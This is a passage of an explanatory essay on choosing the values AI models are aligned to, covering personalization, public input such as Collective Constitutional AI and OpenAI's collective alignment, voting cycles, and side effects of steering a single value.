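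Another option is to adapt the model to each user. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analysed people's stated preferences about AI, concluded that a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus", and suggested that developers might benefit from personalizing their models' answers. In *MVPBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could do this, using profiles of 1,500 people in 75 countries. After extra training, Llama 2 models' replies matched users' preferences more than 99 percent of the time, up from 44 percent. But the preferences were for qualities such as creativity, fluency and safety, and GPT-4o wrote the test questions and the reference answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could learn someone's views on nature.

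Personalization works best when a decision affects only the user, such as what to have for dinner. If the fisheries office's model adapts to an official who sympathizes with the trawler owners, the families bear the consequences of that official's preferences.

Developers have also asked the public directly which principles a model should follow. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) collected principles from about 1,000 Americans on Polis, an online discussion platform, and trained a model to follow them. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on other tasks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, since the chosen principles also govern the model's answers to people who rejected them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that the process has no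 formal guarantees and doesn't use established results about voting.

Those results matter because a fair vote may have no clear winner. Suppose three groups with equal votes rank the options for the bay as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing families | Trawler ban | Catch limits for everyone | Closure |
| Conservationists | Closure | Trawler ban | Catch limits for everyone |
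| Trawler owners | Catch limits for everyone | Closure | Trawler ban |

Two of the three groups prefer the trawler ban to catch limits, two prefer catch limits to the closure, and two prefer the closure to the trawler ban. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers one of the others. If the office holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the outcome depends on which two options it pairs first.

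In a more international exercise, OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank possible replies to sensitive prompts (*Collective alignment*, 2025). It compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The rankings matched about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest.

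About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 percent of the world's people, and all of them had to read English. The group was therefore closer to a sample of users than of humanity. OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged replies in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. This is a serious gap for questions about nature, because people in rich and poor countries often agree that nature matters but disagree about what to give up for it. OpenAI also made the final decisions itself, so the exercise was more like a consultation.

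OpenAI has since released the rankings and participants' reasons as a dataset called CoVal, which it presents as a way to study disagreements about values, not as a set of correct answers. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment.

One round of consultation wouldn't be enough. Many teams in an earlier OpenAI grant programme found that public views changed often, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that developers may need to regularly ask affected populations for their preferences and update models to match. Developers would then have to decide whether a model should become less green when environmental concern falls during a recession, or reflect average concern over several years.

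### Changing one value can move others

Once developers have chosen a target, they may find it hard to change a model's concern for nature without changing anything else. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measured how four models judged actions before and after trying to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's ten basic values. They used 29,568 combinations of an everyday situation, a value and an action that expresses or suppresses that value. They steered the models with examples in the prompt in most tests, and also gave a small Qwen model extra training.

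Some side effects were easy to see. In one example, a model at a free health fair offered to guide families to the right services and watch their children. After being steered to care less about power, it chose to wait quietly and let the families manage on their own. A model steered to be less insistent about nature might similarly become less willing to warn the office about anything.

To measure side effects across all ten values, Chen and Shen checked whether the values' scores moved together from one sample to the next. Their overall "tax" is

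tax = √(sum of squared correlations between different values / number of values)

With ten values there are 90 such correlations, counting each pair in both directions. If they were all of size *r*, the tax would be √(90*r*² / 10) = 3*r*. Most of the taxes from steering with examples were between 0.10 and 0.15, so the typical correlation was only about 0.03 to 0.05. Chen and Shen emphasize that the correlations were concentrated in certain values, such as conformity, tradition and security. But they were weak overall, which is fairly good news for anyone who wants to adjust a single value.

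Changing the intended value was sometimes the harder part. When Chen and Shen tried to strengthen universalism in GPT-4o-mini, two examples in the prompt lowered the model's universalism score by 0.09, four raised it by 0.18 and eight raised it by only 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1. When they trained the Qwen model to give more weight to security, its average security score fell with both training methods.

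The study steered universalism as a whole, which it defines with two items about nature and seven about other values, such as equality. A developer that weakened universalism to make a model less pro-nature might therefore also make it give less weight to equality, and so to the fishing families. Chen and Shen have released their data and code, so researchers could steer only the two nature items and check whether the model's answers about justice change as well.
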